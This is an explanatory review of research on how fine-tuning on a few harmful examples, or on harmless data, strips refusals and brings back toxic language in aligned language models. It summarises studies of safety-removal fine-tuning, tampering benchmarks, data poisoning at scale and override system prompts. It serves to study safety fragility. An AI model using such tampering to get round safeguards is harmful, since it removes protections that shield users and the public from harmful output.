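# How a few fine-tuning examples bring back toxic and offensive language in aligned language models

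## Detoxification, refusal training and what it would mean to remove a style

A large language model is a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). In pretraining, the network learns to predict the text of a very large collection, much of it from the web, which produces a *base model*. Further training turns this into an *aligned model*, which follows instructions, avoids abusive or hateful language and declines harmful requests. *Detoxification* is any training or intervention meant to make a model less abusive.

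The second stage is easy to damage. Further training on a few hundred examples, sometimes only ten, can undo much of an aligned model's good behaviour. Sometimes this happens by accident, with examples that contain nothing offensive. A popular explanation, which may be right, is that alignment never removed the offensive style and only changed the model's behaviour superficially. But "removed" can mean several things, and the experiments do not all test the same one.

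### How a base model learns to be offensive

A base model assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far, and multiplying these probabilities along a continuation gives the probability of the whole continuation. Pretraining adjusts the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the tokens that actually came next in the training text more probable. Some of that text is abusive, so a model that gave abuse no probability would predict those passages badly, and training would raise that probability.

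Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, measured how much toxic text language models could learn from in pretraining data. They counted a document as toxic if Perspective API, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, scored it at 0.5 or above on a scale from 0 to 1. In the web pages OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-2, 4.3% of documents were toxic, even though OpenAI had blocked a list of offensive Reddit forums. In an open imitation of that collection, the figure was 2.1%. Each collection holds about eight million documents, so even the smaller share amounts to well over a hundred thousand toxic ones. The five models the researchers sampled had learned to produce such text even without a prompt. Among a hundred samples from any one of them, at least one could be expected to be toxic.

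### What alignment training changes

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a comparatively small dataset, using the usual procedure of showing it examples, measuring its error and adjusting its weights. Adjusting all the weights takes a lot of memory, so many people use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices alongside them. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) point out in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* that these matrices come to less than 1% of a model's parameters. Removing them restores the original model, so new behaviour need not overwrite anything.

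Instruction tuning fine-tunes a model on good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains it further using people's rankings of outputs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Contractors wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs for 33,000 prompts, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. Finally, the language model answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more probable. For the largest model, fine-tuning on the example answers took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computing and reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.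 Together, the two stages used less than 2% as much computing as pretraining, which makes it plausible that they changed the model only shallowly, though a short training run can still alter something that matters.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model. Each training example is a prompt with a preferred and a rejected reply, and training raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the method from the goal that RLHF already had. There the trainer wants the model $\pi$ to earn a high reward $r(x,y)$ for its reply $y$ to a prompt $x$, but charges it for straying from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the instruction-tuned model at which this stage began:

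$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big]$$

The second term measures the distance between the two distributions, and $\beta$ sets the price of it. The best possible solution is

$$\pi(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. If one solves this for $r$ and compares two replies to the same prompt, $Z$ cancels, and so preference data can train $\pi$ directly.

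The ideal aligned model is the reference model with its replies reweighted, and no finite penalty reduces a reply's probability to zero. Suppose the reference model answers some hostile message abusively 5% of the time, and abuse earns a reward $5\beta$ lower than politeness. The odds of abuse then fall by a factor of $e^5$, about 148, to roughly one in 2,800. If all the abusive replies earn the same reward, they keep their old proportions among themselves. Dividing out the weights recovers the reference model exactly.

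This does not prove that alignment removes nothing. The formula gives the target of training, which a real run on finite data only approaches, and the reference model is not the base model, because it has already been instruction-tuned. More importantly, the formula describes only output probabilities. A network could reach the same probabilities by keeping its old internal computations and changing when they are used, or by replacing them.

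InstructGPT's results fit fairly well with the idea that instructions switch a toxic style on or off. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and when explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. Alignment at that time had mostly made the style more responsive to instructions.

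### Tone, compliance and knowledge

Offensive tone, compliance with harmful requests and harmful knowledge are separate properties of a model. Tone is how the model writes, compliance is what it agrees to do, and knowledge is what it could get right if it agreed. A model can insult the user while declining to help, or give polite, well-organised help with a fraud. It may also readily agree to explain how to make a poison but get the chemistry wrong.

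Any useful language model has to recognise things that it should not say. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the population believes. A model should recognise the misconception, but should not assert it in half of its answers on the topic. Similarly, a model that moderates a forum has to recognise slurs without using them itself.

Tone and compliance need to be measured separately, though the literature often conflates them. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 330 harmful requests, thirty for each of eleven categories that model providers prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade the replies from 1 to 5 for harm. After OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, 91.8% of its replies received the top harm score, but Perspective API flagged only 1.8% of the same replies, and Detoxify,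 an open toxicity classifier, flagged 2.7%. A study that reports only a harmful compliance rate therefore gives no evidence about tone. The low classifier figures don't rule out a toxic tone in this model either, since requests for malware or a fraud scheme hardly invite abuse.

### Testing for offensive tone

Gehman and colleagues built the standard test of tone from 100,000 web page sentences, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts are themselves toxic. A model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and Perspective scores them. *Expected maximum toxicity* is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over prompts. *Toxicity probability* is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation counts as toxic.

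For GPT-3, the probability of at least one toxic output in 25 continuations was 0.87 on toxic prompts and 0.50 on innocuous ones. If all prompts were equally provocative, a model would reach 0.50 with fewer than 3% of its continuations being toxic. Other researchers report the share of outputs above the toxicity threshold, so two papers' figures for "toxicity" may not be comparable.

One model in the 2020 comparison, CTRL, takes a code that sets the kind of document it writes. Without a prompt, it was clearly less toxic with the code for Wikipedia than with the code for web links. With toxic prompts, the toxicity scores were close, at 0.82 for Wikipedia and 0.85 for web links. The model's weights were the same in both settings, and half a sentence of prompt was enough to cancel most of the code's effect. Later aligned models are far less toxic. In *DecodingTrust* (2023), an assessment of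 OpenAI's GPT models, toxicity probability on innocuous prompts was down to around 1%. However, a system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) written to override the content policy could still make them produce toxic text.

All these numbers depend on Perspective, which is unreliable. It defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study it. The classifier scores a sentence without information about who is speaking to whom. It over-flags African-American English and reclaimed slurs, and it misses hateful text that contains no rude words. An abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Jigsaw also retrained the classifier without announcing each update. When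 Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the same 2020 prompts, the number rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. In a public ranking of 37 models, rescoring moved one model from 35th place to 23rd.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) compared a toxicity classifier with human raters. The raters agreed that detoxification lowered toxicity, but after strong detoxification, most of the outputs that the classifier still scored high were false alarms. This is probably the worst problem for studying small relapses. Of the outputs scoring above 0.5 from the model pretrained on the most strictly filtered text, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Cutting continuations off at 20 tokens added to the false alarms, because a truncated word can look like an obscenity.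 So if later fine-tuning raises a model's measured toxicity from 1% to 2%, someone has to read the outputs to know what came back.

Perspective will remain in service until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and after that nobody will be able to repeat the old measurements. The substitutes also have faults. Hartmann and colleagues note that Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's data and inherits its notion of toxicity, that OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the name, and that with open "guard" models such as Llama Guard, whoever writes the prompt defines toxicity.

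### Testing for compliance

AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench are collections of requests that an aligned model should decline. They are used to measure the harmful compliance rate, the share of requests that the model fulfils, which many papers call the attack success rate. This rate depends heavily on how fulfilment is judged. The simplest method is a program that searches each reply for stock refusal phrases and counts the reply as compliant if it finds none. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found one class of attack that succeeded 96.0% of the time by that standard and 2.7% of the time when a language model judged whether the reply was specific and convincing. Many of the replies contained no refusal because they did not address the request.

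The stricter criteria come from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and Bowen, 2024), which scores how much useful information a reply gives to someone with a forbidden purpose. The paper found that earlier scoring methods greatly overstated jailbreak success, and that getting past a model's refusals tends to make its answers worse. The score therefore depends on both the model's willingness to answer and its competence. That is sensible for estimating danger, but testing knowledge alone requires questions with checkable answers, asked so that a refusal cannot hide the result.

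### Whether a model can forget

Gehman and colleagues also tried to make GPT-2 less toxic by continuing its pretraining on the clean part of a set of about 150,000 web documents. Toxicity probability fell from 0.33 to 0.09 with no prompt, and from 0.48 to 0.23 on innocuous prompts. On toxic prompts it fell from 0.88 but was still 0.59. This led them to ask whether language models can ever fully "forget" toxic pretraining data. They suggested that the models may have memorised it, or that toxic examples may be more salient and so harder to unlearn, but they did not settle the question.

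A simpler explanation for the remaining toxicity is that clean documents rarely contain the kind of text that precedes abuse, so training on them does little to change what the model predicts after such text. Preference training avoids this gap when the rejected replies include abusive ones.

A lower toxicity score does not show that toxic language has been removed from a model. Welbl and colleagues lowered the score without changing the model's weights. They had the model write up to four continuations and returned the first that a separate classifier passed, or the least toxic of the four if none passed. The probability of toxicity on toxic prompts fell from 0.87 to 0.31, a larger drop than retraining had achieved with GPT-2.

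In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the idea that alignment in general is a thin layer the *superficial alignment hypothesis*. It holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They argued that a rather small set of examples should therefore be enough to align a model. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 examples, and in human comparisons its answers were as good as GPT-4's or better 43% of the time. Only 13 of the examples showed the model refusing a malicious or toxic request, but it responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts. Of the ten prompts with malicious intent, it responded safely to only six.

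This is good evidence that a little data can give a base model an assistant's manner, but weaker evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis as a whole. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) says such studies show that lightweight methods achieve alignment to a certain degree, but don't establish how much of alignment is superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats" have no precise meaning, and propose a formal version of the hypothesis in terms of program length. The hypothesis also doesn't mention offensive language. It implies that the toxicity is still in the model only if abuse counts as a format and a format survives when training selects another.

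### Three claims in "never removed"

The machinery claim is that the components that produce offensive text in the base model are still present, and can still work, in the aligned one. To test it, researchers must find those components in the base model, look for them after alignment, and activate them to see whether the model produces offensive text. Showing that the aligned model can still tell toxic text from harmless text is not enough, because a model evidently needs little training on toxic text to do so. Welbl and colleagues trained a simple toxicity detector on the internal activity of a model that had seen only strictly filtered text. Its accuracy score (F1) was 0.73, against 0.78 for a detector trained on the ordinary model's activity.

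The cost claim says that the style comes back cheaply, in examples or in training steps. A convenient measure is the *share of the reduction lost*, the rise in toxicity after later fine-tuning divided by the fall that alignment had achieved:

$$\text{share lost} = \frac{T_{\text{later}} - T_{\text{aligned}}}{T_{\text{base}} - T_{\text{aligned}}}$$

If alignment cut a model's toxic outputs from 40% to 5%, and fine-tuning on school mathematics then raised them to 12%, a fifth of the reduction has been lost. Mathematics problems contain no abuse to learn from, so the added toxicity comes from what the model had already learned. Fine-tuning on abusive text is harder to interpret. Pretrained models can pick up almost any style from a few examples, as LIMA showed for the style of an assistant, so toxicity that returns quickly might be newly learned. A useful control is a model whose developers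 kept abusive text out of pretraining. If that model needs many more examples to reach the same toxicity, the aligned model had kept some of the style.

The distribution claim is the most specific of the three and the easiest to take for granted. It is the claim that fine-tuning brings back the base model's own way of being offensive, with the same targets, vocabulary and triggers, rather than a new style learned from the fine-tuning examples or a stock villain persona. It can be false even when the other two claims are true, if the model uses old components to produce a new character. To test it, one can compare the fine-tuned model with its base model, prompt by prompt, and check whether the probabilities of particular offensive continuations have moved back towards their old values. Average loss per token, the usual measure of how well a model predicts a text, is too insensitive for this.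 Welbl and colleagues proved that a filter which lets every text through with probability at least $\epsilon$ raises the loss per token on a document of $n$ tokens by no more than $-\tfrac{1}{n}\ln\epsilon$. A passage of 500 tokens can therefore become a thousand times less likely while its loss per token rises by only 0.014. A toxicity score doesn't help either, because it would rise just as much if the model had learned its insults during fine-tuning.

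## Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples

In 2023, three research groups found that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples could remove most of an aligned model's refusals. A harmful example pairs a request that the model should decline with an answer that fulfils it. The models in those experiments are now obsolete, but the effect has persisted in newer and larger ones.

### The 2023 experiments

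Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, a Meta model whose weights anyone could download, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune through a paid service. They trained separate copies of each model on 10, 50 and 100 harmful examples, then tested each copy on their set of 330 harmful requests that were not in the training data. The harmful compliance rate below is the share of replies that GPT-4 scored 5, the most harmful, on a scale of 1 to 5.

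| Model | Measure | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Mean harm score | 1.13 | 4.75 | 4.71 | 4.82 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Harmful compliance rate | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Mean harm score | 1.06 | 3.58 | 4.52 | 4.54 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Harmful compliance rate | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuning on ten examples cost less than $0.20 and caused nearly all of the increase in harmful replies. The small dip at 50 examples is a difference of six replies out of 330 and is probably not meaningful. Llama-2 needed slightly more examples, but its rate of harmful replies had also levelled off by 50.

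In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained eight chat models from five organisations on 100 harmful examples each. Before this training, the models answered between 0% and 25.5% of 200 harmful test questions. Afterwards, each answered at least 98%. The researchers checked replies by hand because some began with a refusal but then answered the question. Llama-2-13B-Chat answered 93.0% of the questions after training on 50 examples, 99.5% after 100 and 100% after 500. Human raters gave 76% of its replies after the 100-example training the most harmful of five grades, and 18% the second most harmful.

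In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, on 340 harmful examples. The number of test requests it fulfilled rose from 4 to 56 out of 59. Three of the four requests it fulfilled before fine-tuning were borderline cases, such as an article promoting gambling. About 30 examples had almost the same effect, although more of the answers combined help with attempts to dissuade the user.

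The percentages from the three papers are not comparable. Qi and colleagues counted only replies with the top harm score, Yang and colleagues counted any reply that answered the question, and Zhan and colleagues included answers that came with a warning. After 100 examples, Llama-2-7b-Chat complied 80.0% of the time in Qi and colleagues' study and 98.5% in Yang and colleagues'. The looser criterion probably explains part of that gap, but the training examples and test questions also differed.

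The fine-tuned models also kept their general abilities, so overall damage from the training doesn't explain why they complied with harmful requests. Llama-2-13B-Chat's average over six standard benchmarks fell from 55.8 to 55.1, and GPT-4's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 82.0% to 81.3%.

### The imbalance between the two datasets

Meta used about 100,000 examples in the safety training of Llama-2, according to Yang and colleagues, but fine-tuning on 100 examples undid it. Qi and colleagues pointed out the same imbalance, and noted that their smallest Llama-2 run updated the model's weights only a handful of times. They inferred that current safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes to the model". Many researchers still hold this view. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Safe Data* that alignment may remain "shallow and fragile" if developers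 begin it only after pretraining.

The raw ratio exaggerates the case because the two datasets serve different purposes. A developer needs more data because the model has to learn which of countless possible requests to decline, in every kind of conversation, without declining harmless ones. Someone removing the safeguard only has to teach the model to stop declining requests altogether.

A crude safeguard also takes few examples to build. LIMA was trained on just 13 examples of refusal, a tiny fraction of the data used for Llama-2's safeguard, and it refuses harmful requests much less reliably than Llama-2. A fairer comparison of building and removing safeguards would start from a compliant model, count the examples needed to reach some refusal rate, then count the examples needed to reverse it.

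### Generalisation to new categories

Ten examples can't contain the answers to 330 requests, so the fine-tuned models must have drawn on information they already contained. This shows that a good deal of harmful knowledge had survived alignment. The examples trained the models to use that knowledge to answer harmful requests in general.

Yang and colleagues tested how far this willingness spreads with 200 questions from three categories (illegal activity, hate speech and malware) that they had left out of all the training data. The training examples were all in English, but the fine-tuned Llama-2-13B-Chat answered 98.5% of the questions in Chinese and 92.5% in French, up from under 20% in both languages before fine-tuning. Although the training used single exchanges, the model still gave unsafe answers in the second turn of a conversation in 28 of 30 cases. Drawing 100 training examples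 from ten categories instead of two raised an automatic harm score by only about a tenth.

The GPT-4 experiment is weaker evidence of generalisation because the 59 test requests came from the same pool as the training requests. Zhan and colleagues also wrote 16 harder requests that called for more complex and dangerous answers. When asked directly, the fine-tuned model answered ten of these and refused six.

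An aligned model already complies with almost all requests, so fine-tuning only has to extend that compliance to requests the model used to refuse, without building a new behaviour for each category of harm. If the model handles refusals in all categories in much the same way, a few examples from one category could weaken them all. The change seems fairly specific to compliance, since Betley, Warncke and Sztyber-Betley (2026) report that models fine-tuned to fulfil harmful requests do not show the broad misalignment that training on insecure code produces.

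### Newer models, dose and size

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families. The researchers applied nine methods of tampering, mostly forms of fine-tuning, and used StrongREJECT to score the harmfulness of the replies from 0 to 1. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one method, including five that other researchers had hardened. These scores are worst cases that show what a determined person could achieve, because the researchers searched dozens of training runs for each model and method to find the most harmful result. A typical run would produce less harmful replies.

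The search excluded any run in which the model lost more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Without this condition, the most "harmful" version of Qwen3-8B would help with anything, but its MMLU-Pro score had fallen from 59% to 18%, so it was competent at very little.

In a smaller set of runs on larger models, 64 harmful examples brought Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that training on a single prompt had weakened the safeguards of 15 open language models, including in categories of harm that the prompt did not involve.

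The effect of harmful examples probably depends on their share of the training data as well as their number. *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) describes experiments that mixed harmful question-and-answer pairs into ordinary training data for tasks such as writing database queries. The harmful compliance rate rose steadily with the number of pairs, and with 1,500 it was above 50% for every model and task. In 2023, a few dozen harmful examples had a larger effect when they made up the whole training set, though the studies used different models and tests.

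The best evidence on model size comes from *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024). They fine-tuned 24 open models, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on mostly harmless text in which at most 2% of the examples were harmful. Larger models generally learned to comply with harmful requests faster. By the end of training, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a further rise of about 0.15 on the 0-to-1 StrongREJECT scale, assuming their regression used the natural logarithm. Google's Gemma 2 was an exception. Its larger versions were apparently less susceptible, possibly because the smallest is unusually weak rather than because the larger ones are unusually strong. The results of Hossain and colleagues fit the general trend, as their 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.93 and the 8-billion one scored 0.83.

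StrongREJECT rewards good answers, so a larger model can score higher even if it is no more likely to comply. A higher score therefore doesn't show that its alignment is shallower. Similarly, Hossain and colleagues found that after tampering, instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 scored higher than base versions with similar refusal rates, apparently because their answers were better. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples whatever the subject. Bowen and colleagues raise this explanation, alongside the possibility that safety training is easier to remove from larger models. They suggest checking whether size matters more for harmful behaviour than for harmless behaviour, but did not run that comparison.

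Small differences between doses or sizes are also unreliable because fine-tuning is noisy. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained a small Llama model several times, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, its harmful compliance rate ranged from 73% to 82%.

### What the compliance results support

These experiments are strong evidence that very little training can undo a model's refusals. Models went back to complying with harmful requests in every model family that researchers have tried. The experiments don't directly show that aligned models keep the components that produce abuse, because researchers measured only what the models wrote. The models did keep harmful knowledge, which suggests that they may have kept those components too, but a model can know how to commit fraud without them.

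The distribution claim has less support, because the models these experiments produce clearly differ from the base model. A base model continues text, and when given a harmful request it may ramble or miss the point. Hossain and colleagues found that the base version of Mistral-7B scored only 0.31 on StrongREJECT before any tampering, while the instruction-tuned version scored 0.64. They attributed the difference to the base model's poor instruction-following. The models in the 2023 experiments, however, gave organised and relevant help. Yang and colleagues found no obvious difference in quality between their models and the originals on ordinary instructions. Fine-tuning had removed the refusals and left the rest of the assistant training largely in place.

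This also makes the share of the reduction lost hard to calculate for compliance. The formula divides by the difference between the base model and the aligned model, which is negative for Mistral-7B because the base model complies less, for reasons unrelated to safety. Toxicity is a better measure here because a base model can continue an abusive passage without any skill at following instructions.

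Alignment seems to leave a model's capacity to help with harmful requests mostly intact. If it destroyed much of that capacity, an aligned model should end up far less harmful than its base model after the same tampering. Averaged over the malicious methods, Qwen3-4B scored 0.76 for harmfulness, somewhat below the 0.84 of its base version. The aligned Llama 3 models ended up slightly more harmful than their base versions, with a larger gap only in the smallest model. These scores were measured after an exhaustive search, so they don't show whether the aligned models needed more examples to become that harmful.

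### Few examples and offensive tone

These findings concern what models agree to do, and there is much less evidence about how they write. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) notes that developers often show how fine-tuning lowers toxicity, but that the ways it could raise toxicity have received little attention.

Qi and colleagues' results suggest that a model can learn to comply with harmful requests without adopting an offensive tone. Perspective flagged 17% of the 100 harmful answers in their largest training set as toxic, and Detoxify flagged 27%. After GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned on these answers, each classifier flagged under 3% of the model's replies. The test requests seldom invite abusive language, so this is weak evidence that the model would avoid an offensive tone on other requests.

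Requests for hate speech are a better test, because fulfilling them should produce abuse. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless data, then scored the models' replies to such requests with Perspective. In a Mistral model, average and maximum toxicity rose. In the Llama model, compliance rose but average toxicity changed much less, so compliance rates are a poor measure of tone even for these requests. One Llama reply that the automatic judge counted as fulfilling the request was essentially harmless.

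The most direct experiment would be to fine-tune an aligned model on a few examples of offensive style and compare its toxicity with the base model's. No known study does this, though several come close.

Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models*, trained models on toxic text and measured the toxicity of their output. LLaMA-7B's average Detoxify score rose from 0.03 to 0.45. Models of different sizes, down to a few hundred million parameters, learned toxicity in a similar way, but larger models learned social bias faster. The researchers suggest that bias is subtler and takes more understanding to learn. However, their standard training set had 5,000 examples, half of them unsafe, which is far more than a few. They also made the "aligned" model themselves by fine-tuning LLaMA on safe text, and its safeguards may have been easier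 to weaken than those of a commercial developer's model.

*Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, a forum post, describes fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 2,000 answers that were full of swearing but otherwise meant to be accurate and helpful. The model took on the manner of "someone who swears a lot", and most of its answers were crude rather than dangerous. The post reports scores for alignment with human values, not toxicity, and the automatic grader tended to mark answers down for profanity even when instructed to ignore it.

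*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports the toxicity of GPT-4o after fine-tuning on different numbers of wrong answers to trivia questions, from 10 to 1,000. Average toxicity was highest after 800 examples, at 0.24 on Perspective's scale. The model is unlikely to have learned insults from trivia answers, even wrong ones, so it had presumably learned them earlier. But the 0.24 average is well below 0.5, the score at which researchers usually call a single text toxic. Without the full distribution, the average could reflect either a few very abusive replies or coarser language throughout.

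*Shadow Alignment* is the study closest to this question. Besides testing compliance, Yang and colleagues gave five of their models 964 prompts from ToxiGen, a collection designed to elicit hateful language about different groups, and scored the output with a toxicity classifier. After training on 100 harmful examples, all five models were more toxic, and Llama-2-13B-Chat was 30 times as toxic as before. The researchers had excluded the hate speech category from the training data, so much of the hateful language probably came from pretraining.

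This is the best evidence in these studies that a few examples can bring back offensive language, but the thirtyfold rise is hard to interpret. It could be from 1% to 30% or from 0.1% to 3%, and a well-aligned model starts near zero. The aligned model may also have declined to continue hateful prompts, in which case part of the rise comes from fewer refusals rather than a change of tone. Yang and colleagues studied aligned models because base models converse poorly, and they did not run the same ToxiGen comparison on the base models, so their result can't show how much of the original toxicity returned or whether the base model would have used the same insults.

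## Toxicity after fine-tuning on harmless data

Fine-tuning on harmless data is a cleaner test of what alignment did not remove than fine-tuning on harmful examples, because harmless data contains no abuse for a model to learn. Most experiments with such data measure only compliance, but *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* measured toxicity directly. In it, Will Hawkins, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell of the Oxford Internet Institute compared base models, aligned models, and aligned models they had fine-tuned on harmless data.

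### A direct measurement

Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned versions of six small open models, two generations from each of three companies: Gemma-2B and Gemma-2-2B from Google, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B from Meta, and Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini from Microsoft. They used LoRA and made one pass over Dolly, a set of about 15,000 instructions and answers that Databricks released for training assistants on tasks such as answering questions and summarising text. Microsoft has not released base versions of its Phi models, so only the Google and Meta models can be compared with their base versions.

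Each model then continued 2,400 prompts. Of these, 1,000 were a random sample of the half-sentences that Gehman and colleagues had collected, 1,000 came from the most severely toxic part of the same collection, and 400 concerned race, gender, age and religion, with 100 for each. A hate-speech classifier scored every continuation from 0 to 1, and scores above 0.5 counted as toxic.

| Model | Base | Aligned | After Dolly | Share of the reduction lost |
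|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 86% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% | 197% |
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% | none |
| Phi-3-mini | not released | 3.5% | 6.6% | unknown |
| Phi-3.5-mini | not released | 3.9% | 6.4% | unknown |

Toxicity rose in five of the six models. The number of toxic continuations went from 15 to 144 in Gemma-2-2B and from 26 to 211 in Gemma-2B. A Bayesian comparison of the underlying scores found a credible difference for every model except Llama-2. For Llama-2, the paper's text reports a fall of 0.1 percentage points, but its table shows 0.5. The table is probably right, since its figures for the six groups of prompts add up to 150 toxic continuations before fine-tuning on Dolly and 140 after.

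Two features of the test limit what these rates can show. The classifier detects abuse aimed at a group, such as an ethnic or religious one, so it might miss a model that had only become rude or foul-mouthed. The models also always chose the most probable next token, so a model that gave an abusive continuation a 30% chance could score the same as one that gave it almost none, as long as something milder was more probable. A small shift in probabilities can also make the abusive continuation the most probable one for many prompts at once.

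Dolly may also contain a little objectionable text. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) ran Llama Guard on a cleaned version of Alpaca, a similar instruction dataset from Stanford, and flagged 0.6% of the examples. At the same rate, about 90 Dolly records would be flagged. Some of those would be false alarms, and the rest are probably too small a share of the data to explain a tenfold rise.

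### How much of the alignment was undone

The last column of the table divides the rise after Dolly by the fall that the developer's alignment had achieved. For Gemma-2-2B, that is

$$\frac{6.0 - 0.6}{6.6 - 0.6} = 0.90$$

so one pass over harmless data undid nine-tenths of Google's reduction. With 2,400 prompts, a rate of around 6% has a standard error of about half a percentage point. Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B are therefore hard to tell apart from their base models, and a complete return is possible for both.

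The Dolly-tuned Gemma-2-2B also resembles its base model in which kinds of prompts lead to toxic output. The base model was toxic on 10.4% of the severe prompts and 1.5% of the random ones, compared with 10.0% and 1.4% for the tuned model. On prompts about race, the rates were 12% for the base model and 10% for the tuned model, and on prompts about religion they were 11% and 10%. This is mild support for the distribution claim, that the base model's own pattern of offensive language comes back. Stronger support would require the same individual prompts to produce similar toxic continuations in both models, but the published comparison gives only group totals.

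After fine-tuning on Dolly, Gemma-2B's toxicity reached 8.8%, compared with 5.0% for the base model. The gap is much too large for sampling error, and on the random prompts the rate was nearly three times the base model's. Losing the alignment should only have returned toxicity to the base model's level, so something else must have contributed. Perhaps instruction training of any kind makes this model follow prompts more closely, including abusive ones, and Google's safety training had masked that effect. Fine-tuning the base model on Dolly would test this. If its toxicity also rose to about 9%, the excess would come from Dolly and not from anything that happened during alignment.

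Llama-2 is an exception, since fine-tuning on the same data brought back none of the toxicity that Meta's alignment had removed. Alignment had also reduced toxicity the least in Llama-2, by less than a third, compared with nine-tenths in Gemma-2-2B. On prompts about gender, the aligned Llama-2 was more toxic than its base model, with 15 toxic continuations out of 100 compared with 7. The small overall reduction left little toxicity to regain, but it doesn't explain why Llama-2 regained none.

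Hawkins and colleagues suggest a way to decide between two explanations for the rise in toxicity. If fine-tuning makes a model forget its safety training, each model should move towards the toxicity rate of its own base model. If the model is instead learning something from the new data, all models trained on that data should converge on a similar rate. They leave this test to future work, but their table offers some evidence. Before fine-tuning on Dolly, the aligned models had toxicity rates from 0.6% to 6.3%. Afterwards, five of the six were between 5.8% and 7.3%, and Gemma-2B was higher. Among the four models with a known base, the one with the most toxic base ended up least toxic, and the one with the least toxic base ended up most toxic.

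Four models are too few to tell whether fine-tuning moves them all toward a similar level of toxicity or returns each to the level of its own base model. The results look more like the first, but the base models lie between 5.0% and 9.2%, so the numbers would be roughly the same either way.

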